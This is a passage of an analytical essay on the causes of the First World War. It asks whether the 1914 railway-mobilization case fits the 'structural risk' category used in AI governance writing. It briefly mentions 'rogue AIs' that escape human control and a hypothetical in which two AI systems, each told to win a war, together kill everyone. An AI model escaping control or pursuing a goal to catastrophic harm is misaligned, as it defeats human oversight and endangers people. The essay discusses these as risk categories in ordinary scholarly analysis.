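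Yuri Danilov, who ran operational planning, objected even more strongly when he returned to the capital. The Warsaw district bordered both enemies. Leaving it out of a partial mobilization would expose the armies facing Austria-Hungary, and including it would alarm Germany, which Sazonov hoped to avoid. Danilov also argued that if Germany then entered the war, the army would have to start a general mobilization with reservists and trains already committed to the partial one.

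On 29 July the Tsar cancelled the general mobilization order and replaced it with a partial one. The generals spent the next morning persuading Sazonov to support general mobilization, and he persuaded the Tsar that afternoon. Yanushkevich had said that once the order came he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to cancel it again.

The Russian case best supports the organizational reading, because a minister asked for a smaller measure during the crisis and found that the staff had not prepared it. Still, a partial mobilization was possible. The order went out on 29 July, and the districts began calling men up. The generals' real objection was that it would leave Russia badly placed if Germany attacked. This was a judgment about what Germany would do, which a foreign minister was at least as well qualified to make, but they presented it as a technical fact about mobilization.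 Moltke had similarly mixed judgment with technical fact when he dropped the eastern plan.

It is less clear that a well-prepared partial mobilization would have kept the peace. By 30 July Sazonov thought war with Germany was coming anyway, so he was less interested in mobilizing only partially. Van Evera's doubts about how much Russia's inflexible plans mattered also suggest that better plans might not have prevented war.

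### Routines and professional interests

The political scientist Jack Levy took up this kind of explanation in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986). A routine is a procedure, such as calling up reservists, that an organization prepares in advance and follows when a familiar situation arises. Routines limit what leaders can order quickly. To explain why the plans of 1914 were so rigid, Levy draws on Van Evera, including his point that civilians did not know what the military staffs had planned.

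Ignorance explains more in Russia than in Germany. Sazonov learned only during the crisis that there was no plan behind his proposal, whereas the German chancellor had known about the plan to invade Belgium for more than a year and a half. Germany had only one plan because Moltke had deliberately dropped the other, for stated reasons. Routine explains, at most, why nobody reopened the question later.

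Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) compares French, German and Russian planning and emphasizes professional interests. Snyder argues that a military organization's own interests, such as autonomy, prestige, growth and wealth, often override rational calculation, and that officers then reason in biased ways to justify the plan they prefer. On this account, a military doctrine can make war more likely even when the weapons do not. This directly challenges the railway story, in which the danger comes from the technology.

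French politicians distrusted the officer corps after the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had convicted an innocent Jewish captain of treason, and many wanted shorter service and heavier reliance on reservists. A strategy of immediate attack needed well-drilled men with long service, so it protected the kind of army that professional officers wanted. In Russia, one group of planners wanted to concentrate on Germany and another on Austria-Hungary. They compromised, and Russia promised to attack both with forces that were too thin.

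The German evidence in Gross's chapter fits Snyder only in part. If the staff had mainly wanted the army to grow, Schlieffen should have fought for more troops, but he avoided quarrels with the War Ministry and planned with units that did not exist. In one exercise of 1904 he assumed 36 reserve divisions. His officers doubted this, so the next exercise used 23, and the real deployment plan that year had 20. The War Ministry resisted expansion because it feared that more reservists would lower the army's quality. The exercises do support Snyder's point about bias, since a staff that judges its own work can go on treating a plan as sound without the troops to carry it out.

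The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* lists organizational politics among the causes of Germany's path to war, along with nationalism and pessimism about the future. Treating organizational politics as one cause among several seems about right.

### "Organizational" in writing on AI risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, has four main categories: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AIs, meaning systems that escape human control. In the paper, organizational risks are chiefly accidents that happen because the organizations building AI are complex and have a weak safety culture. Such accidents could happen even with no malicious user and little competition, and one of the paper's examples is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The paper treats competition between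 states as a separate, structural cause, which it places under the AI race. Its scheme would therefore split the railway example, with careless planning inside a general staff in one category and the rush to mobilize in another.

More recent work makes the split harder to keep. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the Challenger case. An organization breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the breach counts as normal. They describe four mechanisms behind this, which fit the staffs of 1914 unevenly:

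- Production pressure puts the burden of proof on whoever urges caution. The staffs were certainly under pressure to be ready sooner, but it came from rival armies.
- False assurance from prior success treats the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Prussia's quick victory in 1870 may have worked this way, although it came against a single enemy without allies.
- Structural secrecy means that the division of labour keeps information from those who need it. This fits Germany best, since Schlieffen gave his memorandum of 1905 to his successor and not to the war minister, who would have had to find the missing troops.
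- Erosion of independent oversight happens when regulators grow too close to those they regulate. German civilians had never really overseen operational planning, so there was little to erode.

Normalization of deviance fits 1914 poorly. Shuttle engineers had seen damaged seals hold on one flight after another, but the general staffs had never run their full timetables, so they had no record of near misses to misread.

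Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at the leading AI companies, which write and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them. They chose their disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They say the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure, a limit that also applies to an argument from 1914.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) widen the idea further in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things.) They argue that safety belongs to a whole system of people, incentives and machines, so testing the parts cannot establish it, and that many accidents happen while everything works as intended. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a piece of 737 MAX software was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

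Zwetsloot and Dafoe made nearly the same observation about the trains of 1914 but concluded that the harm was not an accident. Under Kroll and colleagues' definition, the system would include the general staff, the ministers and the alliances, and a war that this system produced without anyone intending it could count as an accident. Some writers likewise describe Europe in 1914 as a tightly coupled system, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for one in which a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. Such a broad definition excludes almost nothing. If the system includes rivalry between states, readers can no longer tell from the term "organizational failure" whether the staff or the rivalry needs reform.

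### Why the staffs planned as they did

Defenders of the structural view can accept nearly everything above and still argue that competition between states created the problem the staffs were trying to solve. Moltke dropped the eastern plan because France and Russia had drawn closer together and Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan. From about 1910 German intelligence reported that Russia could mobilize faster. On 5 August 1914 Moltke told Bavaria's representative in Berlin that attacking France without going through Belgium would have lost Germany three months and given Russia too great a lead. On this view, anyone who replaced Moltke would have shared his worries and faced the same strategic problem.

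Germany's position between France and Russia allowed more than one war plan, though. In the 1880s the elder Moltke had planned to defend in the west and attack in the east. Schlieffen reversed this in the 1890s, partly because the Kaiser hoped to improve relations with Russia, according to one reconstruction that Gross discusses. Schlieffen and the younger Moltke then disagreed about the Netherlands, which greatly affected how soon the fighting had to start. By 1914 French fortresses and Russian railways had made the old eastern strategy less attractive, but the German staff could have kept it as an alternative.

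Competition is better at explaining why so many armies planned to attack. France, Germany and Russia had different political systems and different quarrels between soldiers and ministers, and Snyder gives each a partly different reason for preferring attack. Three separate domestic causes are unlikely to have produced the same doctrine without some common cause. That could be the fear of being late, or a professional belief in attack that officers picked up from one another, since they read the same books and studied the same Prussian victories. The documents on war planning don't easily separate the two, because an officer who believed in attack would also have feared being late.

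The one-agent test gives a mixed result. A different decision by Moltke in 1913 would have left Germany a way to fight Russia without invading Belgium, which might have kept Britain out, at least at first. It would not have changed Vienna's decision to attack Serbia or settled the Russian dispute. Whether Berlin would have used the option depends on what its leaders wanted.

### Spare plans and outside review

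The most obvious organizational remedy is to prepare more than one plan, as Austria-Hungary did. Its staff had one force for the Russian frontier, a smaller one for Serbia, and a reserve of about twelve divisions that could go to either. At the end of July the chief of staff, Conrad, sent the reserve towards Serbia. When it became clear that Russia would fight, he wanted the divisions in the north, but his railway officers told him that turning them round would wreck the whole movement. Much of the reserve travelled to the Serbian frontier first and reached the Russian front late. This suggests that alternative plans help a government that chooses before the trains leave. A government that changes its mind afterwards also needs a plan for stopping and redirecting the trains, which is what Schelling wanted for bombers.

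Civilian review is the other usual proposal, but the German case is discouraging because the chancellor received the essential facts in 1912 and did not object. A reviewer needs someone other than the chief of staff who can say whether an alternative would work. In 1914 that would have meant railway officers who could report directly to the chancellor, so that Staabs could have made his argument before the war instead of in 1925.

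Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for AI companies. They want safety staff to report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release a product, and they want managers to answer objections in writing. They also suggest a "pre-mortem", in which people assume that a plan has failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. Had the German staff tried one in 1913, somebody might have asked what would happen if a war began in the Balkans and France hesitated. Barkett and colleagues think new rules alone would not be enough, because organizations drift while following the rules.

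Any one government could have adopted any of these measures alone, whereas the international bodies Gavin had in mind needed several governments to agree. A second usable plan would have given the German government a choice, whatever Russia did. But it would not have reassured anyone, because war plans were secret. French officers had to prepare for the attack they expected, and they could not have known that Germany had a plan that left France alone. To reassure its neighbours, Germany would have had to show them the plan, or at least give up something they could see, such as the troops it kept ready to attack Liège.

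## Did leaders choose war knowingly?

A second German war plan would have mattered only if leaders in Berlin had wanted to use it. On the deliberate-choice reading, the leaders of 1914 knew that their decisions could bring a general war and went ahead anyway. Some historians go further and argue that Germany's leaders wanted that war. The first claim is much easier to support, but even it fits poorly with the railway story, in which governments that want peace run out of time.

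### Decisions made before the trains

On 5 July, almost four weeks before it mobilized, Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary. No one was under pressure from a mobilization timetable that day, so the question is what German leaders thought they were promising.

A diary entry about the German leaders' discussion on 5 July records a general view that the Russians, though friends of Serbia, would stay out if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. The historian John Röhl quotes the entry but argues that Germany decided on a European war in that first week. Marc Trachtenberg points out the tension between the entry and Röhl's argument in his essay for the 2017 forum on 1914 by Jervis and colleagues. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottfried von Jagow, was still writing to his ambassador in London that Russia was not ready to fight and that the conflict with Serbia could stay local.

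German leaders knew that Russia might intervene. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had said in February 1913 that Russia could hardly stand by while Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia. On 7 July 1914 a confidant wrote in his diary that Bethmann thought a European war would overthrow everything that existed. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 1969) calls the chancellor's policy a "calculated risk" in its subtitle, and that seems right. He bet that Russia would back down, and he understood roughly what he would lose if it did not.

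Austria-Hungary's case is simpler, since all its ministers except the Hungarian prime minister had agreed on 7 July to provoke a war with Serbia. It declared that war on 28 July, after Serbia had accepted most of its demands. Serbia had mobilized its army on 25 July, but no great power had yet ordered general mobilization. The Common Reader's *Causes At War* dates a Russian "partial mobilization" to 25 July, but Russia was then only starting preparatory measures, and it announced the partial mobilization on the 29th. Austria-Hungary's own railways did not require the haste either, because its army did not invade Serbia until 12 August. By turning down a workable settlement at that point, Vienna's leaders showed that they preferred war with Serbia to peace. It is much less clear that they preferred war with Russia, which they hoped the German promise would deter.

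### Did ministers know what mobilization meant?

Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91) that leaders chose war knowingly. In his view, politicians understood that a Russian general mobilization would lead to war, so the men who ordered it did not stumble into the war. He returned to the documents in a 2017 essay.

About a week before Russia's general mobilization, Bethmann said that if war came, it would be because Russia mobilized in anger before anyone could negotiate. Germany could then hardly go on talking, he said, because it would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning. The chancellor was making the railway story's claim about speed while he still had time to act on it.

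Trachtenberg argues that the Russians' attempts to hide what they were doing show that they also knew the danger. On 24 and 25 July their government decided on measures that would let the army mobilize faster later. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended using clever diplomacy in such a period to put the enemy off guard. On 29 July the foreign minister, Sazonov, assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany, which was untrue. The next day the French advised the Russians to continue their preparations while claiming to slow them.

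The most detailed part of the essay concerns remarks by Chancellor Bethmann on 30 July, which Fritz Fischer wrongly cited as an admission that Russian mobilization need not mean war. If Bethmann believed that, Germany could have kept negotiating, and its leaders were using the Russian order as a pretext. Other historians repeated the point. But Bethmann was talking about the partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary, since Berlin did not learn of the general one until the next morning. He was also repeating, almost word for word, what Sazonov had told the German ambassador, and he went on to give reasons for doubting it.

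Trachtenberg's correction supports Gavin's claim that Germany really was under time pressure once Russia mobilized. But it also weakens the railway story, because everyone who mattered knew this in advance, and a government that knowingly sets off a chain of events has made a choice, even if it dislikes the result.

Trachtenberg also concedes part of the railway story. Late on 29 July, after learning of Russia's partial mobilization, Bethmann changed course, and at 3 a.m. on the 30th he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. Grey, the British foreign secretary, had warned Germany that Britain would probably fight. By the 31st he was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences if they refused a reasonable German proposal. Then news of Russia's general mobilization arrived. Trachtenberg thinks it is "largely correct" to say that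 the mobilization cut short a political process that would normally have ended in agreement.

He adds that the process existed only because of the military danger. Nobody had worked out what settlement might satisfy Austria-Hungary and still leave Serbia sovereign, and governments began to try only when war looked likely. If mobilizing had carried no risk, it would not have frightened Berlin into negotiating. This is a serious problem for counterfactuals that remove fast railways from the crisis, because removing the time pressure might also have removed the diplomacy of the last days.

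Dale Copeland, a political scientist who replied to Trachtenberg in the forum, thinks the argument over mobilizations misses the main point. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because this was a good and perhaps final chance to fight before Russia became too strong, and that Russia and France mobilized because they correctly saw that war was days away. If he is right, the order in which the powers mobilized hardly matters. The chief evidence against him is Bethmann's message to Vienna, which is hard to explain if Bethmann wanted a continental war, unless he sent it for the record. Copeland and Stephen Schuker, the other respondent, do think Berlin delayed largely to put the blame on others.

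Leaders could also have had a choice without feeling that they had one. Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War*, finds that they tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else. On 30 July, hours after trying to restrain Vienna, Bethmann told the Prussian ministers that governments had lost control and that the stone had started rolling. He probably meant it, but he had helped create the situation and could still affect it. Sergei Dobrorolsky, the Russian mobilization expert, was similarly inconsistent after the war. He wrote that the decisions of 24 July had already settled the matter and that the later telegrams were theatre, but he also thought that different men leading the Russian army could have avoided war at that time.

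### Waiting for Russia

The German government's behaviour between 28 and 31 July is the hardest evidence to interpret. The generals wanted to start military measures, but the civilian leaders preferred to wait until Russia had ordered general mobilization, so that Germans would believe they were defending themselves and Britain might stay out. News of the Russian order reached Berlin on 31 July. Admiral Müller wrote in his diary that the mood was brilliant and that the government had succeeded in making Germany look like the victim, and a Bavarian general described beaming faces at the War Ministry.

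Fischer and his followers take the diaries as proof that Germany's leaders had wanted the war all along. Imanuel Geiss, Fischer's best-known student, called Russia's decision to mobilize first a "technical blunder" that let Berlin present an aggressive war as a defensive one. One problem with this reading is that the diarists were officers, while Bethmann and the Kaiser, who had the final say, were gloomy. On 30 July the Kaiser wrote that a net had been thrown over Germany's head.

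The second is that everyone wanted the enemy to look like the aggressor. The French cabinet agreed on 30 July to let the Germans put themselves in the wrong, and Poincaré, the French president, recorded how pleased the cabinet was when Germany declared war. Even governments that would rather avoid a war want others to be blamed if one starts. Waiting for Russia therefore does not prove that Berlin wanted war.

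Germany's delay weakens the speed claim, however. Its civilian leaders held off their generals for several days while Russia prepared, although Germany is usually described as the power that could not wait. They thought the political gain outweighed the military disadvantage, and they may have shared Falkenhayn's view that Germany could safely start later than Russia. They stopped waiting only when they learned of Russia's full mobilization.

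The generals had better reasons for impatience than Fischer allowed. Ulrich Trumpener showed in 1976 that German army intelligence knew a good deal about Russia's secret preparations. When Moltke warned on 28 July that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day, he was at least partly reacting to real Russian preparations, as the pre-emptive version of the story requires.

### Eyes open

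*The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007), by the political scientist Lieber, is the boldest recent statement of the deliberate-choice reading. He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, "eyes wide open", expecting it to be long and bloody. In his account, they had no bold plan for a quick victory, did not lose control of events, and did not attack for fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, almost none of the railway story is true, and much of Jervis's and Van Evera's theorizing about 1914 loses its best case.

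Lieber draws on evidence that had recently become available about German military planning. His claim that German planners expected a long war is well supported. In 1905 Moltke predicted that even a war against France alone would be long and tedious and would exhaust the German people, whether or not Germany won. In May 1914, when his Austrian counterpart asked what would happen if the attack in the west failed, he shrugged and said he would do what he could. On 28 July he wrote of a war that would destroy the civilization of almost all Europe for decades. The historian Stig Förster has found prewar studies in which the general staff judged it impossible to encircle the French army.

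The claim about domination is weaker. Förster himself finds the decision baffling, because men who foresaw a long war did little to prepare the economy for one. Niall Ferguson estimates that Germany was spending about 3.5 percent of its national income on defence just before the war, which is modest for a state about to try to dominate the continent. Trachtenberg accepts that Germany had long-standing ambitions, but wants evidence that they drove the decisions of July, since they could have existed without causing the war.

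Lieber's denial that Germany feared its enemies would move first is hard to reconcile with Moltke's warning of 28 July. His denial that the Schlieffen Plan was a blueprint for quick victory is close to Zuber's argument, which most specialists reject. Jack Snyder disputed Lieber's article the next year in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008). Defensive realists hold that states mostly seek security and often fight because they misjudge how to get it. Snyder had a stake in the dispute because his own study of the 1914 war plans centered on military misjudgment.

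### The same railways, four earlier crises

Between 1908 and 1913 Europe went through the Bosnian annexation crisis, the second Moroccan crisis and two Balkan wars without a general war. The railways and alliances were much the same as in 1914. In those years at least, leaders who wanted to stay out of a war managed to.

The winter of 1912 is the closest comparison. In November the Russian war minister, Sukhomlinov, pressed for military measures, but the prime minister, Kokovtsov, thought they might well lead to war and blocked them. On 4 December Grey warned the German ambassador that Russia could not accept a second humiliation like the one over Bosnia in 1909 and would fight if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. The Kaiser called in his generals and admirals. According to *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), they decided to withdraw the support already promised to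 Vienna. They also put off any general conflict until Germany had carried out a large army bill and widened the Kaiser Wilhelm Canal for its biggest battleships, which would take until the summer of 1914.

Fischer thought this meeting decided on war and only postponed it. Almost no historian now agrees, and in 1988 he denied ever having claimed it. Moltke did say there that war was unavoidable and that sooner was better, but even if the meeting postponed a war, that does not mean it set a date for one. More important for the railway question, Berlin held Vienna back in 1912 but encouraged it in 1914, and the railways do not explain the change.

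The comparison with the four earlier crises rules out the idea that fast mobilization made war nearly certain in any serious crisis. If each crisis had carried a 50 percent chance of general war, Europe would have had only about a 6 percent chance of avoiding war in all four. With a 20 percent risk each time, that chance rises to 41 percent, so railways could still have made every crisis quite dangerous. The comparison also provides little evidence about what happened after a general mobilization, because no earlier crisis got that far.

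Earlier crises also affected later ones. Grey's warning shows how Russia's retreat in 1909 made another retreat harder in 1912. In St Petersburg, the men who thought Russia must accept almost anything to avoid war were losing influence. An assassin killed Stolypin, a prime minister who held that view, in 1911, and the Tsar dismissed another, Kokovtsov, early in 1914. Even if the railways stayed the same, the German plans and timetables changed. The German staff dropped its eastern deployment plan only in April 1913, so Germany had an alternative to attacking France during most of the earlier crises.

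### Why 1914 looked better than 1917

Russian railway building gave German leaders a reason for war that was independent of the events of late July. Each new Russian line to the frontier would shorten the head start that Germany's plan depended on. Once Russia could assemble its army as fast as its enemies, the plan would fail even if Germany carried it out perfectly. German leaders expected Russia's rearmament to peak in about 1917.

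A simple comparison shows how this could favour war. Suppose a government values peace at 0, a war now at −6 and a war in three years at −7. Fighting now is the better choice only if it thinks the later war is more than about 86 percent likely. If new Russian railways and troops make the later war worse, at −10, the threshold drops to 60 percent. The numbers are invented, but the comparison does not depend on whether Russia is about to mobilize, whether anyone can recall the trains or how long the diplomats have to negotiate.

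Bethmann more or less confirmed this reasoning in February 1918, in a private talk that Jarausch quotes. He said that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and cited the constant threat of attack, the growing likelihood of war in the future, and the generals' claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. But Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte both deny that Bethmann was thinking about preventive war in July 1914, and by 1918 he had reasons to share the responsibility with his generals.

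Schuker rejects the reasoning itself because, he writes, German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army and strategic railways. On his account, they had no good grounds for putting the chance of the later war in the comparison above at 60 percent or more. Jervis replies that fear of a rearmed Russia does not look unreasonable to a student of international politics. German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army as well as its railways, but the railways mattered more to Germany than they would have to a state whose plan did not depend on a head start.

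This leaves the puzzle at the centre of Snyder's 2014 article *Better Now Than Later*. Power is relative, so if Germany's position was worsening over time, Russia's and France's was improving, and they should have wanted to wait. Yet he finds that all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. According to *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, a notice from his institute, SIWPS, he attributes this to anxieties about allies and to domestic politics, which shaped each power's calculations.

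French officials fit this explanation well. They could count on Russia if war began over Serbia, but not if it began over a purely Franco-German quarrel. General Castelnau, the second-ranking French officer, wrote on 30 July that France would never have a better occasion. On 6 August, Poincaré privately thought that a successful American mediation would be the worst thing that could happen to France, because it would leave Germany as strong as before. Bethmann had expressed a similar worry for Germany in November 1912, when he argued that it must stand by Austria-Hungary or fight later with only a weakened ally.

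Some of the evidence that the powers all favoured 1914 as the year for war is weaker than it looks. Castelnau also believed that France would technically be better off fighting a year later. Sukhomlinov took a hard line in ministerial meetings but made sure, through informal channels, that Sazonov knew how weak Russia was. Jack Levy questioned the premise in *Everyone's Favorite Year for War* (Snyder and Levy 2015). Schuker adds that preventive-war thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to soldiers, who had far less influence there than in Germany.

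Attack plans made the problem worse, as Van Evera's account would suggest. An article on the political science site Good Authority argues that the powers' preparations for immediate attack frightened their neighbours and encouraged the idea that an early war might be a way out of the danger. If the German army had planned only to defend, it would have had less to lose from Russian railways.

### Where historians stand

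In 1972 Geiss wrote that Germany's predominant part in starting the war was beyond dispute. In 2007 Röhl still saw a near-consensus on the responsibility of Berlin and Vienna. By 2014 R. J. W. Evans, reviewing six new books, thought Fischer's thesis "almost dead". Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the most influential of the new works, gives much more space to Serbia, Russia and France.

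That change does not revive the argument that railway timetables caused the war. It shifts some of the blame from Berlin to St Petersburg and Paris, which means more leaders knowingly took risks. Others, including Otte and David Stevenson, treat the war more as a tragedy than as a crime. This view fits the railway story better, but a tragedy can also consist of bad choices.

Many specialists still accept much of Fischer's case. Schuker thinks that most of it survives Trachtenberg's criticism of the footnotes. Jervis, introducing the exchange, declines to judge it, but he finds Schuker's criticisms of Clark convincing and prefers the books by Otte and Martel. He is confident that historians will never settle on one view for long. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* similarly describes each consensus of the past century as "fragile and short-lived".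 Few specialists now argue that Germany planned the war years ahead or that nobody decided anything. Historians still disagree about how likely leaders thought a general war was, and how much they minded.

### "Defensive decisions and uncertainty"

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that, as many argue, the war was largely the result of "defensive decisions and uncertainty". This was a fair report of opinion, and easier to defend in 2019 than it would have been in 1972. As historical claims, "defensive decisions" and "uncertainty" are not equally well supported.

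Leaders were uncertain. Even on 30 July, according to a Bavarian diplomat, Bethmann did not know whether the Russian and French measures were a bluff. The railway story requires a different kind of uncertainty, in which each government fears that the other is about to strike and hurries to strike first. For most of July, Berlin instead felt able to let Vienna go ahead because Russia might be bluffing.

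Whether a motive counts as defensive depends on how far ahead one looks. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia because it feared for its survival as an empire, and Germany may have gone to war because it feared how strong Russia would be by 1917. Both motives are defensive in a sense, but they are also compatible with choosing war deliberately. On this reading, railways still did harm while working as their builders intended, because they changed the balance of power that German leaders expected. However, the 2019 passage's point about "speedy and all-or-nothing" decisions would then explain very little, since a government worried about Russia's strength in 1917 did not need to rush into war in 1914.

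## Does 1914 belong under structural risk?

The evidence on 1914 shows that leaders knew they were risking a general war, and that fast mobilization had made that risk worse. Whether this counts as structural risk depends partly on what the term means. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not set out conditions for it, but their railway passage and contrast between structure and agency imply four: nobody misused the technology, it worked as its makers intended, it changed people's incentives, and the danger would have remained if one person had behaved differently.

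### Malfunction, incentives and misuse

The trains worked. Part of Austria-Hungary's reserve went to the wrong frontier because a commander changed his mind, not because the railway failed. The German war plan, however, failed to defeat France within six weeks. Much of the war's harm resulted from that failure, so this condition fits the outbreak of the war better than the four years that followed.

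Railways also changed incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest several questions for spotting such changes, and for railway mobilization most of the answers are yes. Mobilizing for defence looked much like mobilizing for attack. Railways were a civilian technology with military uses, and every great power had them. Safety also traded off against performance, because a timetable with no slack moved an army faster but left less room to stop it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask whether a technology makes competition look winner-take-all. Many officers in 1914 thought railways did, though Van Evera doubts that moving first gave much advantage.

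The condition about misuse is the hardest to apply to 1914, because misuse does not require malice. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia after Serbia had accepted most of its demands. Germany sent its trains towards neutral Belgium, which it had planned for years to invade. Railways explain the invasion of Belgium much better than they explain the attack on Serbia, so the event that best shows their influence was also one of the war's plainest wrongs.

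### Four people and the one-agent test

The one-agent test counts a case as structural if the danger would have remained even if one agent had acted differently. The result for 1914 can depend on whether "the danger" means the war that began that August or the general chance of a European war in those years. Most arguments about 1914 are about the war that happened.

The case of Nikolai Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, passes the test most clearly. He did behave differently on 24 July, when he agreed to Sazonov's partial mobilization, but within a week his own experts had persuaded him to support general mobilization instead. Dobrorolsky thought that different men at the head of the army could have avoided war, but that would have meant replacing several people at once.

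The test is inconclusive for Tsar Nicholas II. He also tried the alternative, on 29 July, but his advisers persuaded him to reverse course within a day. This looks like structural pressure, although it came from a handful of men. Trachtenberg's account suggests that negotiations might have succeeded if he had held out, but in Van Evera's account, Germany had apparently already decided to attack.

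If Moltke had kept the eastern deployment plan, little would have changed in Vienna or St Petersburg, but the war might have stayed out of Belgium. The 1914 example therefore passes the test for a war in the east but fails it for much of the war's spread.

The test fails most clearly for Wilhelm II. He had withdrawn German support from Vienna in December 1912, when the railways were nearly the same, and no general war followed. The comparison is imperfect because Russia was less willing to back down by 1914. Still, if he had refused to support Vienna on 5 July, there would probably have been no general war that August. It is much harder to say whether one would have started by 1917.

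On 5 July 1914 one man could probably have prevented the war, but by 30 July it is hard to find anyone who certainly could have.

The 1914 case fails the test for Wilhelm, but that does not by itself rule it out as a structural case, because almost any situation with few participants will fail the test for at least one of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a crisis between nuclear powers that fear losing their weapons to a first strike. If one power could credibly promise not to strike first, most of the danger would disappear, as it does in the two-state model of mobilization. A strict reading of the test would therefore exclude their own example.

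A milder version of the test would ask whether somebody else in the same job, with the same information, would have done the same thing. Yanushkevich passes this version, and Moltke probably does too, since another chief of staff would have read the same reports of faster Russian mobilization. Wilhelm still fails, because he himself had chosen differently nineteen months earlier.

### A lens, a category or an excuse

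Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, so on their view it would be slightly confused to ask whether 1914 "belongs" under structural risk. Dafoe later remarked, similarly, that structural risk is not an exclusive category.

They identify two groups of risks that a structural perspective reveals. The first is AI risks with structural causes. For example, researchers who gain a reputation by publishing may release a language model that somebody else uses for mass misinformation, which is both misuse and a product of incentives. In the second group, AI changes the incentives but need not be involved in the final harm, as when it helps an enemy find a country's nuclear forces. The railway story belongs in the second group, since artillery and machine guns killed far more people than trains did.

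On this view, 1914 can count as structural even though German aggression and bad staff work also contributed. But if any risk can be viewed structurally, no event could be a counterexample, and calling 1914 structural is not very informative. A more useful question is how much the danger would have fallen if incentives had been different, and historians disagree about that.

The AI safety researcher David Krueger wanted to keep the word "structural" but objected to "accident" and "misuse". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he wrote that most of the existential risk from AI ("x-risk") is structural, like climate change. He thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when the people responsible should have known better, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted it. He expects something in between, in which somewhat selfish people accept a small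 chance of catastrophe in exchange for a large personal benefit.

That describes Bethmann in July 1914 fairly well. He probably didn't want a general war, but he knew that backing Vienna might bring one, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits his decision well.

The best argument against Krueger's preferred word, "structural", is Rohin Shah's reply in the comments under the post. Shah pointed out that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. "Structural" sounds to him more like a claim that no particular person or organization did wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but still worried that if people avoid structural language, they will just tell developers to be more careful and ignore the incentives that make them careless. Both worries apply to 1914. When Bethmann said on 30 July that the stone had started rolling, he gave a structural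 explanation that conveniently left out who was responsible.

Evan Murphy, another commenter, suggested "gross negligence" or "recklessness" for catastrophes caused by AI with the wrong goals. Rob Bensinger objected that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work will assume the word refers to someone else. The 1914 case supports his objection. Lebow found that the leaders exaggerated the constraints on themselves, and people who think they have no choice are unlikely to notice that they are being reckless.

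Steven Byrnes came closest to describing July 1914 in his exchange with Krueger. He imagined generals in two countries who each tell an AI system to win a war, and the systems together kill everyone. Byrnes would call this neither an accident nor misuse, because each system was trying to do what its generals wanted and neither side need be a bad actor. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say anyone intended the result, since intentions are better seen as incomplete specifications. In 1914, the general staffs had specified an army at the frontier by a certain day, but not what should happen if every other staff managed the same thing.

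### How much they knew

The legal scale that a commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post offered grades a harm by what the person knew beforehand. Its five grades could apply to 1914 as follows:

- Intent means that the person wanted the harm. Austria-Hungary's ministers wanted war with Serbia.
- Oblique intent means that the person knew the harm would follow as a side effect. This would describe the Russian leaders on 30 July if, as Trachtenberg argues, they understood that general mobilization would lead to war.
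- Recklessness means that the person knew there was a chance of the harm. It fits Berlin's promise of 5 July on the calculated-risk reading.
- Negligence means that the person should have known of the chance. Staff officers who prepared a single plan, and never considered how it might trap a foreign minister, arguably belong here.
- Accident means that nobody could have expected the person to know. Few of the people who made decisions in July 1914 qualify.

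If Fischer's followers or Copeland are right, Berlin's grade rises to intent. The same person can also have different grades for different harms. Vienna's ministers, for example, intended a war with Serbia but probably only risked one with Russia. Lawyers usually count taking a risk as reckless only if the risk was unjustified. Sazonov could argue that his was justified because war was coming anyway and Russia would have suffered more if caught unprepared.

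The scale is more precise than "accident" and "misuse", but it applies to one person at a time. If several governments were all reckless in the same fortnight, the scale would not explain why, whereas a structural account tries to. A leader can therefore be both reckless and under structural pressure, and many arguments about 1914 go wrong by treating proof of one as disproof of the other.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale risks from AI by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with a failure and branch backwards through every way it could have happened.

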